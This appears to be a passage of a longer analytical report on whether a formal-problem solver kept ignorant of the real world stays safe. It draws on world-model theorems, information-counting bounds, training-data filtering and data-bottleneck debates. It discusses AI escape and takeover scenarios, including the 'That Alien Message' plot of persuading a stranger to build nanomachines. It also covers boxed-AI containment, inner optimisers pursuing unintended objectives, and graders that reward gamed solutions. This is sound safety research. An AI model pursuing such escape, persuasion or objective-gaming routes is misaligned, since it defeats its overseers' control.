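Deeper goals reduced the error, but hardly at all beyond depth 100. The remaining error presumably came mostly from the agents' own mistakes, which even a perfect reading of them would reproduce. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recipe still worked, and its average error shrank with goal depth at roughly the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its conditions.

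However, the experiment is weak evidence about model-free systems, because each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The test shows that the recipe can recover such a model without access to it, but not that model-free training produces one.

The errors are also larger than they look. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all combinations of state, action and outcome. For any state and action, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so guessing zero every time would give an average error of 0.05. If the averages include all the impossible transitions, the best result of 0.031 is moderately better than that guess, and the agents with the least training did much worse.

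### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red flag and the blue flag pursues the better goal half the time, so it achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the hatch. The new version therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. Its bound is also looser. For a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest error rises from 0.02 to about 0.03 at depth 1,001, and from 0.07 to 0.12 at depth 101. An agent with a low failure rate must still have the knowledge even if it acts randomly, though the randomness makes that knowledge harder to infer from its behavior.

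The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if all states look identical and the agent never finds out where it is or whether it has achieved anything. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at moving around. With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will reach the button again and again, so its only real decision is which flag to raise at the start. It can make that decision without knowing where it is, but it needs to know how often the hatch opens.

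This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and all states look the same to it, the agent can be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what an agent must learn in less extreme cases, and suspects that the theorem might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. These gaps matter because real agents usually have incomplete information and limited time.

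Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The outsider can ask the agent to choose between one success in a row and several failures in a row. Suppose it prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. If the agent is perfect, then

$$(1-p)^4 \le p \le (1-p)^3,$$

so *p* lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. With goals of this kind the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the general bound of Theorem 1. An agent therefore doesn't need to be good at every conceivable goal before its choices reveal a model. Richens and colleagues likewise note that their own proof uses only a small set of goals.

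### A model in pieces

A few months later, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) objected in *World Models in Pieces* to the assumption that one failure rate covers every goal up to depth *n*. They proved that for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the present state will have a failure rate above δ on some sufficiently deep goal.

Small errors compound over many steps. If an agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to get one step right, and a goal requires that step 1,000 times, its chance of success relative to the best agent's is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. The original theorem still holds for any fixed depth, but the idea that agents must learn an ever more accurate model as their goals get longer applies only to agents that remain competent at those lengths.

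Lu and colleagues instead look at one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. If an agent does well on these, with δ below 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

The new limit is considerably tighter for reliable agents with short goals. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and *n* = 11, it is about 0.05, compared with 0.22 from the original theorem. With δ = 0.1, however, the new limit never falls below 0.03, while the original one keeps shrinking as *n* grows. Richens and colleagues had also given a sharper estimate for reliable agents with long goals, so the advance is smaller than a comparison with the general bound suggests. The certification procedure also requires the true transition probability, which limits its use in environments that nobody has measured.

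A solver is still more likely to learn parts of a world model than a complete one. Lu and colleagues point out that many tasks on websites depend on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting a form. An agent can know these steps well and be completely wrong about the rest of the site. A solver may thus have an accurate model of a few real things that its tasks depend on, and that may be enough for a harmful plan.

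### Which world the solver has to model

In all these results, the "world" is the environment that the goals are about. If every goal is about a proof checker, a solver that can handle deep goals must contain the checker's rules. The theorem does not imply that the solver contains anything about electricity, operators or the computer it runs on. Harder goals inside the checker require a more reliable model of the checker, but not a model of anything outside it.

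*General agents contain world models* presents its result as a warning to developers who hope to reach general AI without the difficulties of modelling complex, open-ended environments. The warning is well founded for goals in the real world, but it has little bearing on a solver that only proves theorems, since its designers can supply the checker's rules themselves. The title is therefore easy to misread as saying that every powerful solver must come to understand the real world.

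An older theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that cope with changes in their environment rather than with new goals. According to *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, the intuition is that an agent can keep control of an outcome despite disturbances only if it knows what affects that outcome, what affects those causes, and so on. Richens and colleagues show that coping with such changes takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals, since it requires knowing which of two related things causes the other. A solver of formal problems can do without this knowledge too, because the rules of logic don't change while it works.

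The situation is different for a solver that has to restore a broken web service. It might need to back up the data, restart the machine and then confirm that customers can log in. To do this and many similar tasks reliably, it must have information about how real machines respond to its actions. If some tasks require a colleague's approval, it must also have some information about how colleagues respond. The engineer in the robot example is also part of the environment, so a robot that chooses well between repairing the machine and fetching her has information about where people are and how easy they are to find.

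A solver still needs a world model when people carry out the actions for it. The outsider in the proof needs only the agent's first action for each goal, which a planning program reveals when it displays its advice. If people who followed the program's plans would nearly always do about as well as possible, over many real-world goals with several sub-goals each, then the program contains a model of the real world. This applies to Karnofsky's tool AI, which was meant to have such a model anyway, and to any supposedly ignorant solver that gives good advice about the world.

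### Trying instead of predicting

Universal search seems to contradict all this, since it is general yet has no model even of its task environment.

Goal depth counts sub-goals, not steps. Proving a theorem has only one sub-goal, which is to eventually reach a state where nothing remains to be proved, so even a proof with a million steps has depth 1. If a proof exists and the prover can always start again, a program that picks proof steps at random will find it with probability 1, given unlimited time. Theorem 1 has no useful implications for this case, and Theorem 2 doesn't cover it either, because it deals with results at the very next step.

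The goals in Theorem 1 don't allow this kind of persistence. The hatch must open the right number of times in exactly ten trials, and an agent that misjudges the odds can't start over. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death might put animals in a similar position, since an animal that gets only one attempt has to predict what will happen.

A solver can therefore do without a model wherever mistakes do no harm and time is unlimited. Mistakes do almost no harm in a proof checker, because the solver can undo a failed step. AlphaProof can find out what a proof step does by running Lean, so for this purpose the checker is literally its own best model, as Brooks's slogan says of the world. But any practical solver has limited time, so it has to predict which steps are promising to avoid spending most of that time on useless ones.

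The real world rarely meets either condition. Zhu notes that real environments may lack both accurate simulators and attempts that use few resources and can be undone, and that learning from scratch by trial and error may take too many resources. An engineer cannot test a million wing designs on planes carrying passengers. A solver that has to get things right the first time in the physical world needs to predict that world, unless someone else makes the predictions and includes the results in the problem.

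### Containing a model and planning with it

A system can contain a model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. For example, an enormous table could list the best first action for every goal. An outsider could recover all the transition probabilities from it, even though looking up an action involves no prediction or comparison of alternatives. An earlier version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which suggested that agents use the model, so "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

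Even this weaker claim goes beyond some older ones. According to a well-known theorem from 1970, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" can be a rule to take the same action in every state. They also discuss theorems in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, which show that a consistent decision-maker acts as if it had beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may have nothing to do with the facts, and one may be able to assign them even to an agent that acts at random. The new theorem connects the agent's choices with the true probabilities, so the model is at least accurate.

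A system that contains a world model but doesn't plan with it today may start to after more training, or its owner may extract the model and attach a planner to it. This matters for safety because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate model can in principle provide good actions for any clearly defined objective without further data. But the argument from ignorance is about what the solver itself will do, so it still matters whether the solver plans internally.

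Researchers have to examine a network to find out whether it has learned a world model. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent world representations* (2022), they showed that its internal activity represented the position on the board. When they changed that activity, the network's predictions changed as though the position were different. This shows that the network used a representation of the board, but not that it looked ahead. A representation of the present state is only part of a model that predicts what actions will do.

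In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), which Richens and colleagues cite, Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence that a network had learned to look ahead. The network had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. It had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The researchers could tell from its internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes, and they could make it follow a different plan by changing that activity. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

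This is much better evidence of planning than the theorem offers, because the changes to the network's activity show that the plans affect what it does. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one small game, so it doesn't show how common such planning is. Still, it means designers cannot rule out planning just because they didn't build it in, and a search of this kind is a possible starting point for an inner optimiser. But the network planned only about boxes and squares and, like a chess program, had no information about anything outside its task environment.

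The outsider's recipe might also help to test whether a solver is still ignorant of the real world. Someone could give the solver real-world goals and check whether its choices follow the real probabilities. If they do, the solver has a model of that part of the world, but it may have one even if they don't. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent may have knowledge that its choices don't reveal, for example because it is bad at planning, and that examining its internal activity directly may find what their method misses.

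## How much real-world data a useful solver needs

A solver can learn about the real world only from data that depends on what the world is like. Its designers would like to know how much it could work out from a little of this data, and how much it needs before its answers are useful. A simple counting argument gives bounds on both.

### The counting argument

Suppose a solver might be in any of 2^*K* worlds, all equally likely, and has to name the right one. It receives *n* bits of data and then guesses. There are only 2^*n* possible messages of that length, so even if the solver names a different world for each message, it can name at most 2^*n* worlds in total. In all the others it guesses wrong, whatever it receives. Therefore

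$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{2^n}{2^K} = 2^{-(K-n)},$$

and the solver needs at least *K* bits to be sure. With 30 bits of data and 2^40 worlds, it will be right at most once in 1,024 tries. Neither intelligence nor computing time appears in the formula, so the limit is the same for every solver.

Only data that could differ from one world to another counts. A proof checker accepts the same proofs in every world, so a prover can collect billions of verdicts without receiving a single bit about the real one. The same is true of the games that AlphaZero played against itself. (Accidental clues from code and hardware are another matter.)

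A useful answer rarely requires the solver to know exactly which world it is in. Suppose no single answer works in more than a fraction *f* of the possible worlds. Since *n* bits can lead to at most 2^*n* different answers,

$$P(\text{success}) \le 2^n f,$$

and the solver needs at least log₂(1/*f*) bits to be sure of success. A bridge with a generous safety margin will stand even if the steel is a little weaker than expected, so the problem can leave the strength of the steel vague. A drug may have to fit one particular protein. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and if every chain of 300 were equally likely, it would take about 1,300 bits to say which one the drug has to fit. That is only about 160 bytes, but no amount of thought can replace them.

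### Laws and accidents

A reasoner that prefers simple explanations does not treat all worlds as equally likely. If a world *w* has probability *P*(*w*) before the data *D* arrive, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)} \le \frac{P(w)}{P(D)}.$$

To become nearly certain of *w*, the solver must therefore see data it had considered about as unlikely as *w*, or more so. A law that takes ℓ bits to write down has a prior probability of roughly 2^(−ℓ), so about ℓ bits of good evidence may be enough to establish it. An equation of 25 characters is about 200 bits long, while one uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits.

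Keeping the solver's input small therefore does little to stop it from discovering simple laws, but it does more to stop it from learning facts that are accidents of history. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, and knowing all of physics doesn't make it any shorter. The human genome takes a little under a gigabyte. Languages, street plans, suppliers' prices and the habits of a particular company also owe much more to history than to any short law. A plan to deceive a particular person would depend on many such facts, so a solver that has received only a few thousand bits probably lacks the facts it needs. It may still guess some general truths about minds or machines, since those could follow from simpler principles.

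### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that a mind could learn a great deal from very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to change in brightness, one at a time and about a second apart, and each change is one bit. After a month and a half, the changes total 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

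People notice that the message is a grid of 32-bit groups and that neighbouring groups are similar, and they eventually conclude that it is probably a picture of a five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second grid arrives showing that some of the objects have moved, and physicists begin to work out the laws of motion there. Much later, humanity learns enough about the senders to talk its way onto their internet and get an unsuspecting stranger to mix the ingredients for its first nanomachines. By then, half a billion years have passed on Earth but only three days for the senders.

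Half a megabyte is far longer than any set of physical laws people have written down, so the counting argument doesn't rule out the early discoveries. The takeover needs much more data, which humanity gets when the senders teach it some of their words and give it internet access, and when it reads their physics papers. The story is good evidence against the idea that a small first message is harmless, but the escape depends on the senders continuing to add data.

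Yudkowsky went further and concluded that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. The blogger and computational physicist titotal took this to mean that the frames would make the correct theory of gravity likely, and argued that they could not.

Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each of them roughly ten billion times as hard. (titotal calculates that this attraction alone would move an apple by one ångström in ten seconds. The correct figure is about thirteen, which is still far too small for a webcam to detect.) The camera records two objects falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses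 attract. To keep that idea, the system would have to suppose that a body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture lies out of view. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

titotal accepts that two frames of a slightly turning apple might be enough to infer solid objects in three dimensions. After that, each new frame adds less, because it mostly repeats the last. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on produces an enormous file with almost no information about the room. Scientists got further by isolating one variable at a time with equipment made for the purpose, such as the 160 kg ball that Henry Cavendish used to measure gravity. titotal also admits to a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass that accompany the argument are computer graphics, and the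 software that produced them contains no theory of gravity at all.

These objections refute the claim that titotal attacks, but Yudkowsky's wording was more cautious than that claim. Mathematicians can invent curved geometries without any data, and a system that considers every short theory would eventually consider general relativity. This would be of little practical use, because the system would have no basis for choosing that theory over countless others.

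### Data and computation

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that the amount of data limits a solver less than its ability to work things out from that data. The post calls everything that follows from the data the "maximum inference", and distinguishes this from what a system can actually work out. For example, a map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through several hundred cities, but trying every route would take longer than the universe is likely to last, and nobody knows an exact method that is quick in every case. The post assumes for the sake of argument that three pictures of an apple contain enough information to discover gravity, but still doubts that any superintelligence would discover it from them.

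On this view, an intelligent system is fast because it reuses abstractions it has already learned, and a system that starts with no knowledge has no abstractions to reuse. Designers could build in a tendency to favour the right hypotheses, but that tendency would itself be knowledge from another source. The author concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible.

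The claim that a general solver needs plenty of real-world data goes too far. Universal search is fully general without any knowledge of the world, although the argument does explain why it is so slow. A commenter raised AlphaZero as another counterexample. The author had answered a similar point by saying that millions of games are a lot of processing, which is true, but none of that processing used real-world data. Another commenter suggested that a system needs either plenty of good data or plenty of computation, and this weaker claim seems right.

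Another reply makes titotal's argument less reassuring. A system can keep thousands of hypotheses in memory and act on whatever most of them predict. It can expect an unsupported apple to fall without choosing between Newton and Einstein. Similarly, a solver could act on the belief that somebody reads its answers, even if it doesn't know who or why.

Designers therefore shouldn't rely much on the size of a solver's input to limit what it can learn. *That Alien Message* itself gives a more dependable limit, which is that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is completely uncorrelated with. A gigabyte of chess positions from self-play may reveal less about people than a single sentence of English.

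### What different problems require

Problems differ enormously in how much a solver has to know about the real world before it can solve them:

| Problem | What the solver needs from the real world |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or winning at Go | Nothing, since the rules define success completely |
| Laying out a circuit | A list of parts and connections, and rules for spacing them |
| Choosing an alloy or a drug | Measured properties of materials or molecules |
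| Building a chip factory | Detailed knowledge of machines, suppliers, laws and people |

Some of the specifications in the second row are long. A circuit with a million two-input logic gates takes about 40 million bits to write down, because specifying the source of each input requires 20 bits. That is nearly ten times as long as the message from the stars. Yet most of those bits only describe how the circuit is wired. A solver might guess from them how its designers' computers do arithmetic, but very little about the designers.

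A hundred measured constants, each to four significant figures, take up only about 1,300 bits. In principle, a solver could calculate many properties of a metal from the short equations of quantum mechanics, but for most materials an exact calculation is far too long, so people measure the properties instead. Designing a drug also requires data about the human body, because no one could calculate from physical law which proteins evolution happened to produce.

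Byrnes used the example of making a faster CPU, the main processor of a computer, to show how quickly the requirements grow. To help with the whole job, an AI would need detailed knowledge of how existing chip factories work and which tools engineers can easily get. It would have to understand compilers, the programs that translate code for the processor, probably with plenty of sample code. It would also need an English description of what counts as a working CPU, and a way to discuss the trade-offs between speed, cost and power. Byrnes expects a truly general AI to go further and design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

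A solver without a world model could do parts of this, such as checking that a circuit multiplies correctly, which is pure logic, or arranging its parts to keep the wires short, which is a geometric puzzle. Predicting whether the chip will overheat requires measured constants, and deciding which calculations are worth speeding up requires knowing which programs people run. Human engineers can supply that knowledge and hand over the formal pieces one at a time, but then they do much of the work the general AI would have done. Byrnes thought only a few extremely narrow slices of the job would be the same in a universe with different physics.

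He made the same point with two imaginary teams. Team A has an AI that understands people, their language, their technology and their economy. Team B's AI understands none of these, so there are many tasks that only Team A's can do. Byrnes described three opinions about Team B:

- Its AI is so useless that nobody need discuss it.
- Its AI could still do something decisive for the world's safety.
- Its AI has little direct use but offers a safe way to test ideas for controlling AI.

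Byrnes mostly held the first opinion, with some sympathy for the third. He was very sceptical of the second because he knew of no proposal for safe AI that was held up by an unproven theorem.

The person Byrnes was arguing with hoped that technology, and perhaps the economy, would be as safe a subject for an AI to learn as Go is. After the CPU example, this person conceded that the loss of performance might be a serious problem, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a boxed AI could do. That request is reasonable, since nobody has measured how much of an engineering project people can turn into formal problems. Byrnes is probably right about a company that wants to build a factory, but his verdict is too harsh for a company that already has one and wants a better layout for its next chip.

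### Data that favours no world

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed that such an AI should be trained only on inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. His example was a universe in which the AI's builders are octopus-like minds made of organosilicon, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits.

This would work for the same reason as the earlier argument about a solver's two models of its own actions. If two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the data don't change the odds between them, however much data the solver receives and however well it reasons. This makes the rule much stronger than a limit on size. The solver could still imagine our universe, but it would have no evidence of being in it.

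Strict compliance is hard because even ordinary inputs carry evidence about our world. Decimal numbers suggest that the builders have ten fingers. If a civilisation of octopuses would use base ten only one time in eight, a single decimal number is three bits of evidence for humans. The choice of problems also counts as an input. Mathematicians anywhere might ask about prime numbers, but a long series of questions about one encryption standard would suggest a civilisation that uses it. In practice, designers could treat the rule as a limit on total evidence. They would estimate how many bits of evidence each input gives for our world, and stop well before the total was enough for a dangerous plan. These estimates would be rough, because they depend on guesses about what other civilisations would do.

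The rule also excludes most engineering. Byrnes pointed out that the chemical industry would look very different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, as would the clothing industry if people lived underwater. A solver that follows the rule can prove theorems, play abstract games and check software against a formal specification, provided the software doesn't reveal too much about our universe, but it cannot choose an alloy. That would require the properties of real metals, which distinguish our universe from the other one.

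### Science without people

A less strict approach gives the solver information about physics and chemistry but not about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for avoiding human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and reviewers like how its plans perform on made-up test cities. If the AI has no model of human judgement, their approval is independent evidence that the plans are good. If it does have one, the plans may be good, or they may only be the kind that people approve of. The reviewers cannot easily tell which, because they are relying on their own approval to judge the plans.

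Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, included a version of the idea called "STEM AI" in a 2020 survey of proposals for safe advanced AI. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings for signs that it was modeling anything else. Hubinger thought such a model might be valuable for developing new technologies but would be a poor choice for running a company or designing public policy.

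This compromise gives up much of the protection that davidad's rule offers. A solver that understands electronics could work out that it runs on a computer and that its memory operations produce radio waves, though guessing what would persuade an operator would be much harder. The compromise still has some merit, because for many of the disasters that people worry about, knowledge of human behaviour is more dangerous than knowledge of the physical world.

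It is hard to teach a solver science without also teaching it about scientists. Textbooks are full of advice to students, and research papers contain arguments meant to convince a reviewer. Tables of measurements and formal equations reveal much less about people, but they leave out most of what engineers know about why designs fail. The transit example also shows that engineering problems can require data about people. Railway planners have to know when passengers travel, and even a table of journey times is a very simple model of human behaviour.

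### How far artificial data can replace text

Experiments can help determine whether a solver could learn good methods of reasoning without reading human text. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on artificial data before or instead of natural language.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion parameters on about 30 million tokens of an artificial language made of brackets, and then on ordinary English from the web. In this language, the most successful of those they tested, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to predict English as well as an identical model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone, which is 33% fewer. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English.

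In tests on a smaller model, random strings and strings that simply repeated themselves made later learning worse. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the matching rule, helped less than the brackets did. Too much training on brackets also did harm. With the best language, the smallest amount Hu and colleagues tried, about 30 million tokens, worked best.

After the bracket training, they also identified the half of the smaller model's attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others) that mattered most for brackets. After the model had also learned English, that half alone predicted English much better than a random half did. The model had evidently reused its bracket-matching heads. It is less certain that this gave the model a head start in grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes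 that the benefit persists in larger models but has another explanation.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated training data from grids of cells whose states change according to rules computed by a small neural network. A first stage of 164 million tokens of this data improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made it up to 1.6 times faster, in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. It helped more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that data from simple algorithms can teach skills that ordinary text does not, and that the benefits last through later training on specific tasks.

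All these experiments add artificial data to human text. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested how much a model could do without any human text. Bloem fed random characters through neural networks with random weights, and often fed the results through further random networks. The output looks like nonsense but contains patterns that a model can learn to predict. After training on about 20 million such sequences of 512 characters each, the model had to predict text from Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which it had seen.

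It did much better than chance on all of them. On the real texts it also beat a simple statistical model that counts which characters tend to follow which in the passage so far, and larger models did better than smaller ones. It did worse on some very easy artificial tasks, such as predicting six random bits repeated in reverse order.

This is consistent with the counting argument. Random computation contains no information about German, but the model gets that information from the passage itself, reading up to 511 characters before it predicts the next character. Pretraining gave it a general ability to find patterns. Bloem likewise describes what such models learn as general computational structure rather than knowledge of the world.

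Bloem then trained the model further on Wikipedia or on the source code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final accuracy as a model trained without the artificial stage, but needed about a million fewer sequences of real data. The artificial stage had used 20 million sequences, so this method increases the total amount of training unless many later tasks reuse the resulting model.

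*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) chooses its artificial data more carefully. Unlike Absolute Zero, its system starts without human text, because both of its networks begin with random weights. One network writes programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward when its programs push the second in the direction it has recently been learning, so the difficulty should rise as the learner improves. The learner's error on natural data, which it never trained on, fell predictably as computing power increased. It could also learn new tasks from a few examples in its input.

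These results make a general and ignorant solver more plausible than the provers of 2025 and 2026 do. They show that some of what a model learns from text is general pattern-finding, which it can also learn from brackets or random programs. But predicting the next character of a web page is very different from proving a hard theorem, and none of these models has proved one. The tests also understate how much artificial data could help a solver of formal problems, because predicting English requires facts about the world and proving theorems doesn't.

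### Removing what a model should not know

Developers could also start with human text and remove the parts they consider dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the most thorough test of this in an openly available model, filtered out documents related to biological weapons and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

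The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to refuse or forget, had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Evidently, it is much harder to teach a model a subject it never learned than to undo its training to refuse or forget.

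However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, such as in web search results. Bloem's model did much the same with German. A solver can therefore use facts in the problem statement that it didn't learn in training, so designers have to filter the problems as carefully as the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered out biological weapons, a small subject with a distinctive vocabulary. An ignorant solver would require much harder filtering, because people and computers appear in nearly every kind of writing, and removing them would leave little except formulas and code without comments. A model might also reconstruct a missing subject from related ones. One forum commenter suggested testing general intelligence by removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then giving the model the problems that led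 people to invent the field and seeing whether it reinvents it. The same test would show how long a clever solver stays ignorant of what its designers left out. *Deep Ignorance* cannot answer that question, because its models, at 6.9 billion parameters, are small and weak by the standards of 2026.

### The dispute over data bottlenecks

Economists and AI forecasters also debate whether AI systems could become superhuman at everything while working mostly inside a data centre. If they could, an ignorant solver might easily become a knowledgeable one.

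Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that most tasks offer them nothing to practise on. Programmers leave their work behind as text, but most other people leave only descriptions and advice. For example, there is no public archive of successful negotiations that a model could learn from step by step. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of chess games. Even a thousandfold gain in learning efficiency would not help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

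Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming test would not have satisfied the software's human maintainers. A data centre that improved its models against such tests might only get better at passing them. Reed's more speculative reason, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so before then there is no data to simulate. Reed warns readers that the essay makes bombastic claims and calls the claim about missing data partly a guess.

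Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a learning method can work in many fields even if each network it trains works in only one, as AlphaZero showed. AI researchers inside a data centre could therefore develop a much more efficient learning method on digital tasks and then apply it to real jobs. Forethought accepts that the resulting systems would still need real-world data, but thinks people could collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience per occupation.

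Companies might refuse to share such records, but Forethought expects most of them to agree eventually, because AI developers could pay well or promise to use a company's data only for that company. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the burst of progress in the data centre. That estimate assumes learning methods that don't exist yet. Reed's view fits the evidence from current systems better, but it is less informative about what a much better learner could do with the first records it received.

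Both sides accept the counting argument's conclusion that a system cannot learn real-world jobs without real-world data. A better learning method wastes fewer bits, but it still needs as many as the task requires. The two sides disagree about how long it would take to supply those bits, and for a deliberately ignorant solver that time affects safety as well as usefulness. If learning remains slow, an owner who connects the solver to the internet will have some time to notice how its abilities are changing. If Forethought is right, a few months of recordings could be enough to turn a very good theorem prover into something that understands most human work.

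## What harder problems do to the search

Suppose the owner never connects the solver to anything and only gives it harder formal problems. The solver receives no new facts about the real world, but it still has to change, because methods that work for short proofs fail on long ones.

If a prover can choose among ten steps at every point, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps. At a billion sequences per second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years. If the prover first guesses a useful halfway statement and proves each half separately, it has to try at most 2 × 10^10 sequences, which takes 20 seconds. Even if only one guess in a million is useful, the search takes about eight months on average.

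A practical solver therefore has to set sub-goals and decide when to give up on one, since a badly chosen intermediate statement may have no proof. As Nate Soares (2015) noted in *MIRI's Approach*, a realistic agent has to plan how to divide its resources among its activities, or it will waste computation on outcomes it is bound to rank low. If the same kind of sub-goal keeps coming up, the solver can save time by building a specialised routine for it, such as one that only proves inequalities.

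This solver plans, manages a budget and builds tools, much like the agents that people worry about, but so far all of that activity concerns statements and proofs. Writers on AI safety have suggested several ways a hard enough search might still become dangerous.

### Inner optimisers

Designers can write a search procedure, as AlphaProof's designers did, but training can also produce one that nobody designed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of such optimisers, which it calls mesa-optimisers. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search.

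They argue that varied tasks favour inner optimisers. Training can store good responses in a network, or it can build a procedure that works out a response when the problem arrives. Let *N* be the number of different kinds of problem and *P* the total effort of training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours. If the network's own search contributes *x* bits to every problem and costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to build, training does best with

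$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right).$$

The fraction is the effort left over for stored responses, which training has to spread across all *N* kinds of problem, whereas the same search procedure serves them all. Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training. With ten kinds of problem, those 100 bits would provide 10 bits of stored responses for each kind, so storing is much better. With 1,000 kinds, they would provide only a tenth of a bit for each, so search is better.

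Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that each kind of problem needs a completely different response. This fits mathematics poorly, because a single trick can prove thousands of theorems. Stored tricks are therefore more useful to a prover than the formula implies.

Their other argument applies even to a single task. In a maze with 1,000 two-way forks, the correct route takes 1,000 bits to store. A general routine for solving any maze may be shorter. Training that favours short descriptions could therefore produce a routine that solves every maze, even if the training used only one maze. Universal search strongly favours short descriptions.

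Designers can discourage inner optimisers by penalising computing time, which favours stored responses, by training each system on a narrow range of tasks, or by building in a search procedure so that the network gains less from learning its own. Time penalties and narrow training have bigger drawbacks as problems get harder, so built-in search is probably the most practical option for a solver. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that learning to predict humans encourages inner optimisers, because humans are optimisers themselves. A solver with no data about people at least avoids that risk.

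An inner optimiser's objective can differ from the one its designers trained it for, because training selects networks only for their behaviour. Suppose a system learns to reach the doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Simple substitutes for the intended objective also take less computation to pursue. If humans cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than reacting to pain.

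A theorem prover trained on problems where good steps nearly always shorten the remaining statements might learn to search for short statements. It would then get stuck on a hard theorem whose proof has to pass through a longer statement. This would make it worse at proving theorems but no more dangerous, because the checker would still reject anything that isn't a proof.

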